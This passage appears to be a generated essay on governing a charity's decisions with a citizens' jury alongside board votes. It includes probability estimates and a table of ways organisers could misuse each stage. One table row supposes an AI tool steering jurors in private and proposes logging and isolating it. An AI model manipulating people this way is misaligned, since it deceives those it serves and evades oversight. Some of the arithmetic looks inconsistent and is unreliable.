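A proposal should need the jury's consent as well as the board's approval, and the board should vote before it learns the jury's verdict. Suppose a harmful proposal needs four of five board votes, each member gives way with probability 0.3, and someone misleads the jury with probability 0.3. The proposal would pass the board alone 3.1 percent of the time. If the board votes without knowing the jury's verdict, the proposal passes both 0.9 percent of the time. If the jury reports first, and its approval raises each board member's chance of giving way to 0.6, the figure is 10.1 percent (0.3 × 33.7). That is about three times the risk with no jury, and the charity would have spent thousands of pounds on the jury. Board members should read the jury's evidence and its reasons on both sides, then vote in secret.

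| Point of control | How someone could misuse it | What the board should demand |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Wording it so that one answer sounds reckless | Approval of the wording by a supporter and an opponent |
| The lottery | Replacing dropouts with friendly volunteers | A draw that outsiders can watch, with reserves drawn at the same time |
| The briefing | Leaving out a scheme that failed | A page written by each side, and access to original documents |
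| The experts | Inviting a weak speaker for one side | Each side picks its own, and jurors can call others |
| The facilitator | Cutting off doubters | No stake in the outcome, and a private way for jurors to complain |
| The summary | Dropping an awkward objection | Jurors check it against their own notes and can add a dissent |
| Any AI tool | Steering jurors in private | No link to the payment system, and a full log that the auditor can read |

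Another charity's auditor might organize the jury for a fee. The charity's own finance office should not do it, because it works with the payment system every day. The board should also ask for a private vote on arrival, after the briefing, after the experts speak and after the discussion. If eight of the twelve jurors change sides right after reading the briefing, the auditor should check the briefing first.
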